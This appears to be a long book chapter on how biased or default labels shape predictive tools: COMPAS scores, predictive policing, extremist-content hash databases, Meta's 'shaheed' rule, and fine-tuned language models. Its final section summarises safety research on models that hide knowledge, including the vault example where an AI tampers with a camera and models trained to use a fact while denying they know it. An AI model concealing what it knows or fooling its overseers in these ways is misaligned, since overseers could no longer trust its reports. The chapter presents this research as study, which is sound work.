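In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores for about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with the new criminal charges they faced over the next two years. Among people with no new charges, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a high score, and ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Critics replied that the right test was whether a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups, and that it did.

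Both findings can be true if the groups have different rearrest rates. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and police rearrest 500 people in group A and 300 in group B. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who are later rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are later rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and rearrested | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 200 | 120 |
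| All people not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 17% |

The tool is equally precise for both groups, but its false-alarm rate is more than twice as high for group A. Later research proved that no imperfect tool can equalise both kinds of measure when the groups' underlying rates differ.

Neither side had a separate measure of offending. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that ProPublica used the same benchmark as the algorithm. Suppose that 60 of the 120 "false alarms" in group B committed new offences but were never caught. The tool's precision would then be 80% for group B, compared with 60% for group A, and the tool would fail the critics' test. Statisticians can calculate how much hidden offending would reverse a finding, but the court records don't show how much there was.

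ProPublica's data also contained an error. According to Barenstein's *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the journalists applied a two-year cut-off only to people who had not reoffended. This kept too many reoffenders in the data and inflated the reoffending rate.

Researchers nevertheless adopted the file as a standard test for methods meant to make algorithms fairer. Bao and colleagues consider it a poor benchmark. Its two-year follow-up includes arrests made after a case has closed, although the tool was supposed to inform decisions before trial. Some researchers also treat the recorded arrests as the truth and add artificial errors to them to test methods for repairing labels. One of the paper's authors, while reviewing submissions to leading conferences, repeatedly found experiments that treated a "high-risk" prediction as the result a defendant would want, apparently because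 the dataset codes it as the "positive" label.

Bao and colleagues advise researchers who only need an example to use a well-designed simulation instead. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in this field, repeats the warning against using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods, but credits the dataset with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness.

### Defendants with no outcome

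Nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done after release, so the selective labels described earlier affect the data behind real tools. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) reports that Northpointe built its pretrial scale from data on 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, all of whom had been released.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge detains 40 of them, perhaps after hearing in court that they had threatened witnesses, and police later rearrest 12 of the other 60. The recorded rearrest rate is 20%. If the judge had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 12%, if none of the 40 were rearrested, to 52%, if all of them were. A developer who leaves the 40 out of the training data assumes they would have behaved like the people the judge released. If the judge was good at spotting danger, the model will underestimate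 the risk of releasing everyone with such a file.

Most of the Michigan defendants were supervised after their release, which may have prevented some arrests. The labels record only what happened under those conditions, so they can hide the risk a defendant would pose without supervision, just as extra care hid the asthmatics' risk from pneumonia.

Defendants can also be labeled "not rearrested" because they were in jail. Lansing counted anyone without a new arrest in two years as not rearrested, even though some of them spent part of that time in jail. She lacked the data to correct for this, as did the developers when they built the original scale.

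Recent local tests of the PSA cannot fill these gaps. A2J Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) compares scores with outcomes among people released between 2016 and 2020. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tests the tool in South Dakota against missed court dates and new arrests, with separate analyses by race and gender. A county can use such studies to learn whether the scores predict its own records, but testing whether they predict offending would require information about crimes that did not lead to an arrest.

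### When predictions create new labels

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that commanders can send patrols there. The officers record any offences they find, and the software trains on those records. One such program, PredPol, was in use in Los Angeles when Ensign and colleagues wrote their paper. It models crime like earthquakes and their aftershocks, so each recorded incident temporarily raises the forecast for that area. Because these records are its only information about crime, it predicts where police will record incidents rather than where crime will happen.

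Ensign and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a simple model. An urn contains a red ball for each past incident in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day, the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching area and put the ball back. The officer finds a crime with probability *λ*<sub>A</sub> in area A or *λ*<sub>B</sub> in area B, and if so, the police add another ball of that colour. If a share *x* of the balls are red, the chance that the next new ball is red is

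*xλ*<sub>A</sub> / [*xλ*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *x*)*λ*<sub>B</sub>].

If the areas have equal crime rates, this is *x*, so the urn has no tendency to return to an even split. The long-run split depends on chance and on the balls the urn started with. If it started with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, and the police could end up sending nine patrols in ten to an area with no more crime than the other.

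If the crime rate is 10% in area A and 11% in area B, the chance of a new red ball is always slightly below *x*. Area A's share therefore drifts downwards, and area B eventually gets every patrol, but this can take an extremely long time. With 100 balls of each colour at the start, area A would still get about 30% of patrols after more than a million new incidents.

The drift is much faster when the software discards old data, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with the Oakland figures for past incidents and drug use, giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the area with the most recorded incidents was getting all the patrols. Based on estimated drug use, it should have received 57% of them when paired with the second area and 61% when paired with the random one.

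The model assumes that police allocate patrols in proportion to past counts, that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and that residents report nothing. The last assumption is reasonable for drug use but not for burglary. When Ensign and colleagues added residents' reports, weighted the same as officers' discoveries, the error shrank. Solving their equation for the Oakland figures gives the busiest area 60% of patrols instead of 57% in the first pairing, and 66% instead of 61% in the second. This result depends on residents reporting crime at its true rate, regardless of where the police are. In simulations of PredPol itself, runaway feedback seemed to persist even with many reported incidents.

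Lum and Isaac had already found such feedback in their Oakland simulation. They ran PredPol on the city's past records and used their estimates of drug use to simulate what officers would find. When they fed these simulated discoveries back into the software, it kept sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use. The simulation relies on those estimates and assumes that more policing in an area leads to more recorded drug crime there. It shows what the software could do in a city like Oakland, but doesn't measure its effects in any real city.

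Ensign and colleagues propose a fix that changes the training data but not the software. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the police discard 90% of the incidents that officers discover there and 10% of those from the other area. With equal crime rates, both areas then contribute the same number of records. In the simulations, the fix brought patrols close to the correct shares, but it can't correct for officers who overlook offences in one area and pursue them in another.

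The same loop could affect court scores, though the evidence is less direct. New York's version of COMPAS uses a person's number of past arrests per year, so extra patrols in a neighbourhood could raise its residents' scores even if their behaviour stayed the same.

### The case for using arrest records

Predicting arrests can be reasonable in itself. A probation department has to plan for the arrests of people it supervises, and a new arrest may disrupt someone's job and family whether or not they are guilty. The case for using these predictions is weaker when deciding whether to jail someone before trial. Bao and colleagues note that American courts accept few reasons for pretrial detention beyond preventing flight and violent crime, and a general rearrest score also counts shoplifting and drug possession.

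Defenders of using violent-crime arrests as a proxy have better evidence. The racial mix of violent offenders that victims describe in surveys roughly matches the mix among people arrested, and police have less discretion over arrests for serious crimes. Fogliato and colleagues accept that arrest rates may be similar on average across the country. But a judge in Memphis is dealing with local defendants, and the difference between Memphis and Nashville would remain even if the two racial groups had identical arrest rates nationally.

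Perhaps the strongest defence is that judges without a score rely on the same records. Liu and colleagues argue that the tools should be compared with judges' own discretion, which can also be biased. They report that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since the state introduced algorithmic assessment in 2017, but caution that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms. Places also use the tools differently. The guidelines for the PSA advise against using it to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, did so for defendants with the highest scores after adopting it in 2015.

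People can sometimes take into account how an arrest record came about. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who took three past arrests as a sign of serious trouble if a defendant was white. If he was Black, they suggested "only that he had been living in New Orleans". A score that counts arrests would be the same for both men. A judge who knows the city could discount the Black defendant's record, but could also ignore the score and treat him more harshly. Some studies suggest that judges depart from the tools' recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones, though it is not yet clear whether this makes detention more or less unequal.

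## Extremist content and the lists that define it

The same video can mean different things depending on who shares it. Suppose the Islamic State films an execution and adds its logo. A supporter posts the video to celebrate the killing, a news site posts it with a report, and the victim's brother posts it as evidence of a crime. Social media companies want to remove the first post, but few people would want them to remove the other two. It is much easier to establish who made a video than why someone posted it, so the labels that train moderation software often depend heavily on the maker.

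### From a listed group to a trained model

The process starts with a designation list. The Islamic State is on the UN Security Council's sanctions list and on American terrorism lists. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps its own list. It bans groups and people whom the US government designates as terrorists, according to its request to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its moderation (Meta, 2023). The company does not publish its list, but the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) describes it as at least as extensive as the American lists.

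A moderator then applies the company's rules to each post. Meta allows users to report on, neutrally discuss or condemn a listed group, but by default it removes posts that don't make that purpose clear. For example, a photograph of a listed person without a caption breaks the rules. If the victim's brother posts the execution video without comment, his post will probably get the same label as the supporter's.

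The company can then share a digital fingerprint of the video, called a hash, through a database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. In the main method for images, software converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to a standard size and turns it into a string of 256 ones and zeros (GIFCT, 2021). Similar pictures produce strings that differ in only a few places, so the software can recognise a resized copy. Video hashing builds on the same method. The hash contains no information about the caption or the person who posted the video, so all three copies of the execution video would match unless someone had edited one heavily.

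After a match, each company decides what to do under its own policies, and removal is not automatic. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) shows a human review before the company acts.

A company can't train a classifier on the shared hash database itself, because nobody can rebuild a video from its hash. But a match can lead the company's moderators to copies on its own service, and their decisions can become training labels. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) confirms that the company uses reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers and to improve its lists of known violating content. No public document found so far traces a particular hash from the shared database into a training set, so that link is an inference.

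Meta also reassesses many of its classifiers for accuracy after each human review. This has the same weakness as a held-out test. If the reviewer followed the default and removed the brother's post, a classifier that flagged it counts as accurate. Meta deliberately sends reviewers the kinds of posts its classifiers handle badly. This should improve the classifiers on difficult cases, but only if the reviewers' rule is right for those cases.

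### What the shared database contains

GIFCT's founding companies began with the UN list because they had no agreed definition of terrorism. GIFCT's *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism* compares 82 official definitions, 18 of which define violent extremism rather than terrorism. Starting in 2017, companies could add a hash of an image or video if they had removed it as terrorist content and a group or person on the UN list had produced it. Nearly all of this material related to al-Qaeda, the Taliban, the Islamic State and similar groups.

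The first exception came after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. GIFCT began to accept attackers' own footage of certain attacks, whether or not the attackers were on a list. In July 2021, material related to the UN list still made up 93.3% of the database, and footage from three attacks made up the rest.

The written manifestos of far-right attackers did not qualify for the GIFCT database because the attackers were not on the UN list and the database did not accept PDF files. GIFCT's three examples include the manifestos of Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and the Christchurch gunman. The man who killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, in 2019 cited the Christchurch manifesto as an inspiration, so its absence from the database was a serious gap. GNET (2021), GIFCT's academic research arm, also pointed out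 that the UN definition it examined covers only those who have already acted, so it misses groups that promote violence but have not yet committed any.

GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) added a route that does not depend on a list. Material can qualify if it meets four conditions:

- No government body produced it.
- It carries a logo, slogan or other mark of a violent organisation or movement.
- The group's core ideology advocates hatred of people for a characteristic such as race, religion or sex.
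- The material itself calls for violence in support of that ideology.

This route includes manifestos and neo-Nazi publications, which GIFCT chose with the help of outside experts. It still leaves out much violence. A video that soldiers film of themselves executing prisoners fails the first condition if their army publishes it. A drug cartel's execution video could carry a logo and still fail the third condition, because cartels mostly kill for money and territory.

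At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six versions of each. About 92% of the hashes had a label for the type of behaviour.

| Behaviour label | Share of hashes with such a label |
|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 75.6% |
| Graphic violence | 16.0% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 6.3% |
| Imminent, credible threats | 2.1% |

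Glorification, the most common label, is also one of the hardest to apply consistently. GIFCT's 2021 definition includes content that "praises, condones, or celebrates" an attack, and people can easily disagree about whether a video does that.

About 13% of hashes had a label for a specific attack. The largest group, with 119,764 hashes, came from the killing of one man in Udaipur, India, in 2022. The Christchurch attack had 90,772. These numbers reflect how many altered copies companies found and hashed rather than how deadly each attack was. The 2025 report does not break the database down by organisation or ideology, so outsiders can't tell how much the wider rules have changed the balance between Islamist and far-right material.

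Companies can record whether they agree with each other's labels, but by the end of 2025 only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback, nearly all of it agreement. Companies may choose which hashes to comment on, so this agreement is weak evidence about the other 98%. Old labels may also be impossible to check. GIFCT's *Annual & Transparency Report 2024* (2025) explains that companies delete the original content after a set period to comply with privacy laws, although the hash can remain.

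### A detector for one group's videos

In February 2018, the British Home Office announced a classifier for Islamic State videos, which it had paid ASI Data Science £600,000 to develop. The company trained it on more than 1,000 of the group's videos. The Home Office said the tool could detect 94% of the group's propaganda with 99.995% accuracy. At that accuracy, it said, only 50 out of a million randomly selected videos would need further human review.

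The 99.995% figure is therefore best read as a false-alarm rate of 0.005%. As with the NSA's courier detector, the tool's usefulness depends on how rare its targets are. If 100 of the million videos were Islamic State propaganda, the tool would find 94 of them and wrongly flag 50 others, so 65% of its flags would be correct. If only ten were propaganda, about 16% of its flags would be correct.

Neither figure applies to extremism in general. Suppose a site has 100 Islamic State videos and 100 neo-Nazi ones. A tool that finds 94 of the first group and none of the second has found 47% of the extremist videos. The Home Office was open about the tool being for Islamic State videos, and it was reasonable to build a detector for one prolific group. But the BBC's headline called it an "extremism blocking tool", and a site that chose it because of that description could have missed half of what it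 wanted to find.

### Missing evidence from Syria

News reports and recordings of war crimes often contain the same flags, weapons and bodies as propaganda. GIFCT's *Risk Mitigation in Applying Government Terrorist Designation Lists* acknowledges that the person sharing terrorist content may be an activist raising awareness, an academic or a journalist. Such footage can also be used as evidence. In 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based largely on videos of killings posted on social media.

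The Syrian Archive, a project that saves footage of the war in Syria, noticed large losses of such videos online in 2017, after YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos. In *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch reported that the project had found about a fifth of the roughly 1.75 million YouTube videos in its collection were no longer online. Human Rights Watch also checked the social media posts its own reports had cited as evidence since 2007, and found that 619 of 5,396 (11%) were gone.

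These figures show how much evidence has disappeared, but not how much of it classifiers removed. Some users delete their own videos, perhaps for safety, and a company that closes an account removes everything in it. The true loss could also be larger than recorded, because the Syrian Archive can only track videos it saved before they disappeared. When software blocks a video at upload, nobody outside the company may know it existed.

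A company that trains a new model on the content it has removed will also train it on these mistakes unless someone appeals and a moderator corrects the label. Many of the people who filmed the war in Syria are dead or have lost access to their accounts, so they are unlikely to appeal.

### The word "shaheed"

"Shaheed" is an Arabic word, also used in many other languages, that people often translate as "martyr". It can describe an attacker or a victim who died in a terrorist attack, a soldier, or someone who died in an accident. It is also a first name. New Zealand's government used the plural for the people killed in Christchurch.

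Until 2024, Meta treated the word "shaheed" as praise whenever it referred to someone on its list, without the usual exceptions for news, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta told the Oversight Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Each removal counted as a severe strike against the user, and users with several strikes could lose their accounts.

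The Board gave examples of posts that this rule would remove. In one, a resident complains about the state of a local road whose name includes the honorific and the name of a listed person. In another, a human rights defender describes the summary execution of a listed person and condemns the government that carried it out. The rule was meant to catch praise of terrorists, but it applied to any post that used the honorific for a listed person. Meta accepted that it was removing speech "not intended to praise a designated individual", particularly by Arabic speakers.

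After the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 and the start of the war in Gaza, the Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others were about Palestinian casualties. The study is good evidence of how people ordinarily use the word but weaker evidence about the rule, because the researchers could see only posts that Meta had left up, and few of those mentioned a listed person or group. Someone would have to read a sample of the removed posts to find out how often the rule removed real praise.

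Supporters of the ban worried that allowing the word would gradually make terrorism seem normal. CyberWell's *Meta’s Oversight Board Loosens Policy Regulating Glorification of Violence* warns that a looser rule would let prohibited content stay online. The Board acknowledged individual cases linking a desire for martyrdom to violence, but found no research showing that use of the word causes violence. It concluded that the ban's harm to free expression was far more tangible.

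In March 2024, the Board recommended that Meta remove such posts only if they break another rule or contain one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has listed. Meta had suggested six signals, including military language. It tested the narrower set on real posts from countries where the word is common and decided that three signals caught the most harmful content. It accepted the change in July 2024. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) confirms that this effectively ended the blanket ban.

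Meta refused two other requests that would have helped outsiders check its labels. It would not publish the number of entries on its list, arguing that totals without the full list would be "data without meaning." It also declined to publish its classifiers' accuracy by language. SMEX, a digital rights group, called the response inadequate. Meta's published replies do not mention correcting the labels on posts it removed under the old rule. If those labels are still in the training data, its classifiers could continue to treat the word as a sign of praise after moderators have stopped.

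### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its moderation during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. The review, which BSR published in September 2022, found an "adverse human rights impact" on Palestinian and other Arabic-speaking users, according to Dawn's *Meta ends ban on word shaheed* (2024).

BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user and left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. One cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software looked for violations much more actively in Arabic. BSR found no intention to discriminate, but described several forms of unintentional bias.

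The designation list was another cause. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians had more reason than most people to mention a listed organisation when discussing politics or daily life. In one case, a contractor's employee added "#AlAqsa" to a block list while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from searches for the hashtag while Israeli police and Palestinians were clashing there.

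BSR made 21 recommendations. According to Meta's *Israel and Palestine Human Rights Due Diligence* (2024), by September 2023 the company had completed nine, was working on ten and had decided against two. It also built a hostile speech classifier for Hebrew, which should reduce the difference in detection but does not change whom the list covers.

A company can quickly make its classifiers stricter, as Meta did when war broke out in Gaza within weeks of that update. Jewish Insider's *Meta to end ban of word ‘shaheed’ after year-long review* (2024) reports that after 7 October Meta lowered the threshold at which its software removed posts automatically, citing a surge in violent content. In two cases that December, the Board found that this change had led Meta to remove posts it should have allowed. When the threshold is lower, any errors in the labels affect more people.

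### Asking for facts and asking for judgements

The wording of a question can change the labels people give to the same material. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (2023), using four sets of examples, each with a rule. One set contained photographs of dogs, and its rule was a housing policy against aggressive dogs. One group of annotators answered factual questions, such as whether the dog looked aggressive, without knowing about the policy, and the researchers counted a "yes" as a violation. Another group read the policy and judged whether each dog broke it.

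The factual questions produced more violations in all four sets. The average difference between the two kinds of label ranged from 8% for photographs of clothing, judged against a dress code, to 20% for the dogs. Models trained on the factual labels also predicted violations too often compared with people's judgements of the rule. People who know that an answer will count against someone seem to allow for circumstances that a list of features leaves out.

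Meta's old rule on "shaheed" resembled the factual version. A moderator only had to establish that the word referred to a listed person, and the company counted that as praise. The study suggests that asking moderators directly whether a post praised a terrorist would have led to fewer removals, though none of its examples involved terrorism. A factual question does help a company with thousands of moderators, because they will answer it more quickly and consistently.

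Annotators may also misjudge a post because they don't know how its author normally speaks. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues examined widely used collections of Twitter posts that annotators had labelled for hate speech or abuse. Posts with features of African American English were more likely to have a label such as "offensive". When the researchers trained a classifier on one collection, it wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive posts in African American English, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users.

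Those error rates are accurate only if the annotators' labels are correct. If the annotators had already marked harmless posts in African American English as offensive, the classifier made more mistakes than the 46% suggests. A second experiment supports this possibility. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate posts in African American English, and told some of them which dialect the post was probably in or what race its author probably was. These workers were significantly less likely than the others to call the same posts offensive, so the information must have changed how they read them.

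That experiment shows that a company can change its labels, and therefore its model, by adding one line to the instructions. It doesn't establish which ratings were right, since some workers may have become too lenient for fear of seeming prejudiced.

### The case for lists

Government lists have advantages over a company's own judgement. The UN and American lists are public, so anyone can check whether a group is on them. Two moderators who use the same list will agree about which groups it covers, whereas they could easily disagree about whether a group has a "core hate-based ideology". A listing also gives a company legal grounds to act. GIFCT cites Canada's 2021 listing of the Proud Boys, a far-right group, which helped companies act against an organisation they might otherwise have considered "awful but lawful".

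Tech Against Terrorism (2023), an organisation that helps companies deal with terrorist content, argues that governments should be responsible for defining terrorist groups. It warns that private companies otherwise have to do so, and may unjustly restrict people who don't meet any legal definition. The organisation compared 12 designation systems and found that they use different criteria. Canada's list depends on a legal definition of terrorism, while Germany's system labels groups as anti-constitutional.

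Governments also use lists against their opponents. The United States designated Iran's Revolutionary Guards a terrorist organization in 2019, and Iran did the same to the American military in 2020. A company that enforced both lists would have to stop people in each country from praising their own armed forces. GIFCT recommends choosing lists with published criteria and checking national lists against those of international bodies.

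A list works well for identifying a listed group's official propaganda, because that depends on who made the material. It is much less useful for judging what everyone else says about the group. The Oversight Board's remedy for "shaheed" reflected this difference by leaving the list in place and changing how moderators interpret posts that mention people on it. Meta also gives up one of the main advantages of using a list by keeping its list secret, because users can't know which names will get their posts removed.

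### Changes since 2025

Lists can change quickly for political reasons. Jones Day's *Mitigating Risk from the Designation of Cartels* (2025) explains that President Trump signed an order in January 2025 to designate drug cartels as terrorist organisations, without defining "cartel". The following month, the State Department designated eight groups, including the Sinaloa cartel. This probably changed little about how Meta treated Sinaloa, because the company's list already covered major drug traffickers designated by the US government. But a Sinaloa execution video could now count as terrorist content under American designations and still not qualify for GIFCT's database.

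People also come off these lists. Ahmed al-Sharaa, who once led al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, became the country's president in January 2025. That November, the UN Security Council removed him from its sanctions list, and the United States lifted his terrorist designation the next day. A 2015 video of him speaking has not changed, but the reason for taking it down may no longer apply. Meta considers taking someone off its own list only once the US government no longer designates them. A classifier that reads a written policy each time it runs could follow such a change at once, whereas one trained on years of content removals would need new labels.

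In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop using automated systems to search for less severe violations and would wait for users to report them, but it kept automated searches for terrorism. X, formerly Twitter, left GIFCT in 2025 despite being a founding member. Seven other companies joined, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic, bringing the total to 39 members. In September 2025, GIFCT revised its procedure for responding to attacks. It can now alert companies when the facts are still highly unclear, and it had used this new kind of alert for six events by the end of the year.

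## What language models learn from a disputed category

A language model has usually learned several definitions of a word like "militant" before an agency trains it. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which may include army statements, court rulings and human rights investigations. The agency can then fine-tune (further train) the model on its own labelled cases. Fine-tuning rewards outputs that match the labels, as the calculation for simple classifiers showed, but that calculation doesn't show what happens to the definitions the model already had.

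### Three possible outcomes

Suppose an agency fine-tunes a language model on strike reports in which analysts labeled unidentified men as militants by default. A new report describes an unarmed, unidentified man of about thirty. The model will probably output "militant", for one of three reasons. Training may have replaced its earlier concept of a militant with the agency's. The model may still have the earlier concept but give the agency's answer to every prompt. Or it may use the agency's definition only for prompts that resemble the agency's files.

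| Effect of training | Answer on the agency's form | Answer to an ordinary question about whether he was a fighter | Information inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the old concept | Militant | Yes | Only the agency's distinction |
| Keeps both, reports the agency's | Militant | Yes | Both distinctions |
| Switches with context | Militant | Unknown, or probably not | Both distinctions |

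Ordinary questions can reveal whether a model switches between definitions, but they can't show whether a model that always gives the agency's answer has lost its old concept. To find out, researchers can examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They can also retrain the model on a few dozen cases labelled under a rival definition. If that is enough to bring the old distinction back, the model probably never lost it.

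### Reporting the world or predicting the labeller

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) provides the theory behind this question. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can look good too. But the system must represent the tampering somewhere to predict the tampered camera's video correctly. The problem is to train a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions about what the system has worked out, such as whether the diamond is still there.

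People can label only the scenes they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would match those labels perfectly. A "direct translator" translates the system's internal representation of the scene into terms people understand. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. If a thief steals the diamond and hides the theft from the camera in a way no person could detect, the direct translator would output that the diamond was stolen, while the human simulator would output that it is safe.

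With perfect labels, nobody knows which reporter training would produce. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, but the mistakes matter a great deal when an institution has a default for unknown cases. In the invented strike file, 380 of the 1,000 labels conflict with the rival definition, and training on each of them rewards a model for predicting the analyst's label.

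The comparison with the vault is limited because everyone agrees on what it means for a diamond to be in a room, which is partly why Christiano and colleagues chose the example. A direct translator could reveal that a man cooked for an armed group and never carried a weapon, but not whether that makes him a militant. Eliciting what a model has learned could therefore help with the labels of men whom analysts classified by default, but it could not settle the dispute over the definition.

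### Models with deliberate errors

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a model can keep correct information while giving wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training label was correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob's labels marked a review as positive if it contained any of 2,000 listed positive words, an approach much like Meta's old rule on "shaheed".

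The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful contexts.

A harder test trained probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probes scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between probes that had learned Bob's errors (0.53) and probes trained and tested on correct answers (0.87). The share of the gap closed varied by subject, from 40% for a set of science questions to 92% for the reviews. Probes on the network's middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked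 Bob's answers.

These models kept both concepts, but their training strongly favored that result. The same fine-tuning that taught Bob's errors also rewarded correct answers for Alice, so a model that lost the correct concept would have done badly on half of its task. An agency's file contains only the agency's labels, so training on it would not reward a model in the same way for keeping a rival definition. A probe also needs trusted cases to learn from. If the agency and its critics agree on all of those cases, as they might about an armed commander and a small child, the probe could learn the agency's rule instead of the rival definition.

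Later researchers have found other ways to recover information that a model doesn't report. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. In the most effective techniques, the researchers wrote the opening words of an answer and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret without access to activations. *MechELK* (2026), which uses activations, reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate persona within the model to report on the model's internal states.

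This work makes it more plausible that a model fine-tuned on an agency's labels would retain other information about the dead. It is weaker evidence about a model's concept of a militant, because the hidden information in these experiments mostly had a known correct answer that researchers could use to check their methods.

### When a strong model copies a weak supervisor

Another line of research replaces the correct labels with a weaker model's labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, using small models in place of the people. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with some errors. They then fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones. If the small model scored 60%, the copy 90% and the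 strong model trained on the small model's labels 75%, that strong model would have recovered half the gap between the other two.

That is roughly what happened on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. Recovery rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for confident predictions, even when they contradicted its supervisor. Recovery was much lower when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

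One of their measurements suggests that training on faulty labels can make correct answers easier to read from a model's activations, rather than erasing the correct concept. Linear probes trained with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original strong models and 78% after those models were fine-tuned on the small models' faulty labels, not far below the 82% that full fine-tuning on correct labels achieved.

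How much a model improves on its training labels depends heavily on what kind of mistakes the labels contain. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels with the same accuracy but different patterns of error. When the errors were random, the student model filtered out many of them and became substantially more accurate than its labels. When the labels came from a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly and barely improved on it. In another test, the researchers put all the errors on the longest examples, and students learned those errors much faster than they learned a small model's mistakes.

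A rule that classifies every unidentified man as a militant is more like the length rule than a small model's confusion. It is short, nearly always applies, and depends on details that reports usually include, so I expect a strong model to copy it.

Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human supervisors much more easily than their strong models imitated small ones, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people write. The strong models in their experiments had no particular practice at imitating small models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Newspapers have described how an agency's analysts count, so a future model trained on the agency's labels may learn to imitate those analysts.

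Later theory helps to explain which errors get through. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that learn by a fixed linear method. In their main case, the student's average squared error is

(the part of the true answer that the student can't represent)² + (the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent)²,

where each square is an average over cases. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The difference is whether the largest errors lie in a direction that the student can represent. A language model can easily represent "male and unidentified", so by this account it would inherit almost all of the agency's default. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a neural network, so this is an analogy and not a proof.

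Other explanations for why students outperform their supervisors are little more promising here. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes several, including penalties that keep the student simple and stopping its training before it absorbs the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against excessive training. But a penalty on complexity does not remove a simple rule, and a student that learns the rule early will still have it when training stops.

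*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) deals with supervisors whose errors are systematic, for instance because they are tied to demographic factors. It proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This could backfire with the agency's default, because the model in the invented strike file gives every man a 97.5% chance of being a militant, so the examples used for retraining would include the wrongly labelled men.

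### Rules that nobody wrote down

A model can sometimes describe a rule that does not appear explicitly in its training data. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned a model on distances between known cities and one unnamed city. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer questions about it. Models trained only on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could write down its definition. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex patterns.

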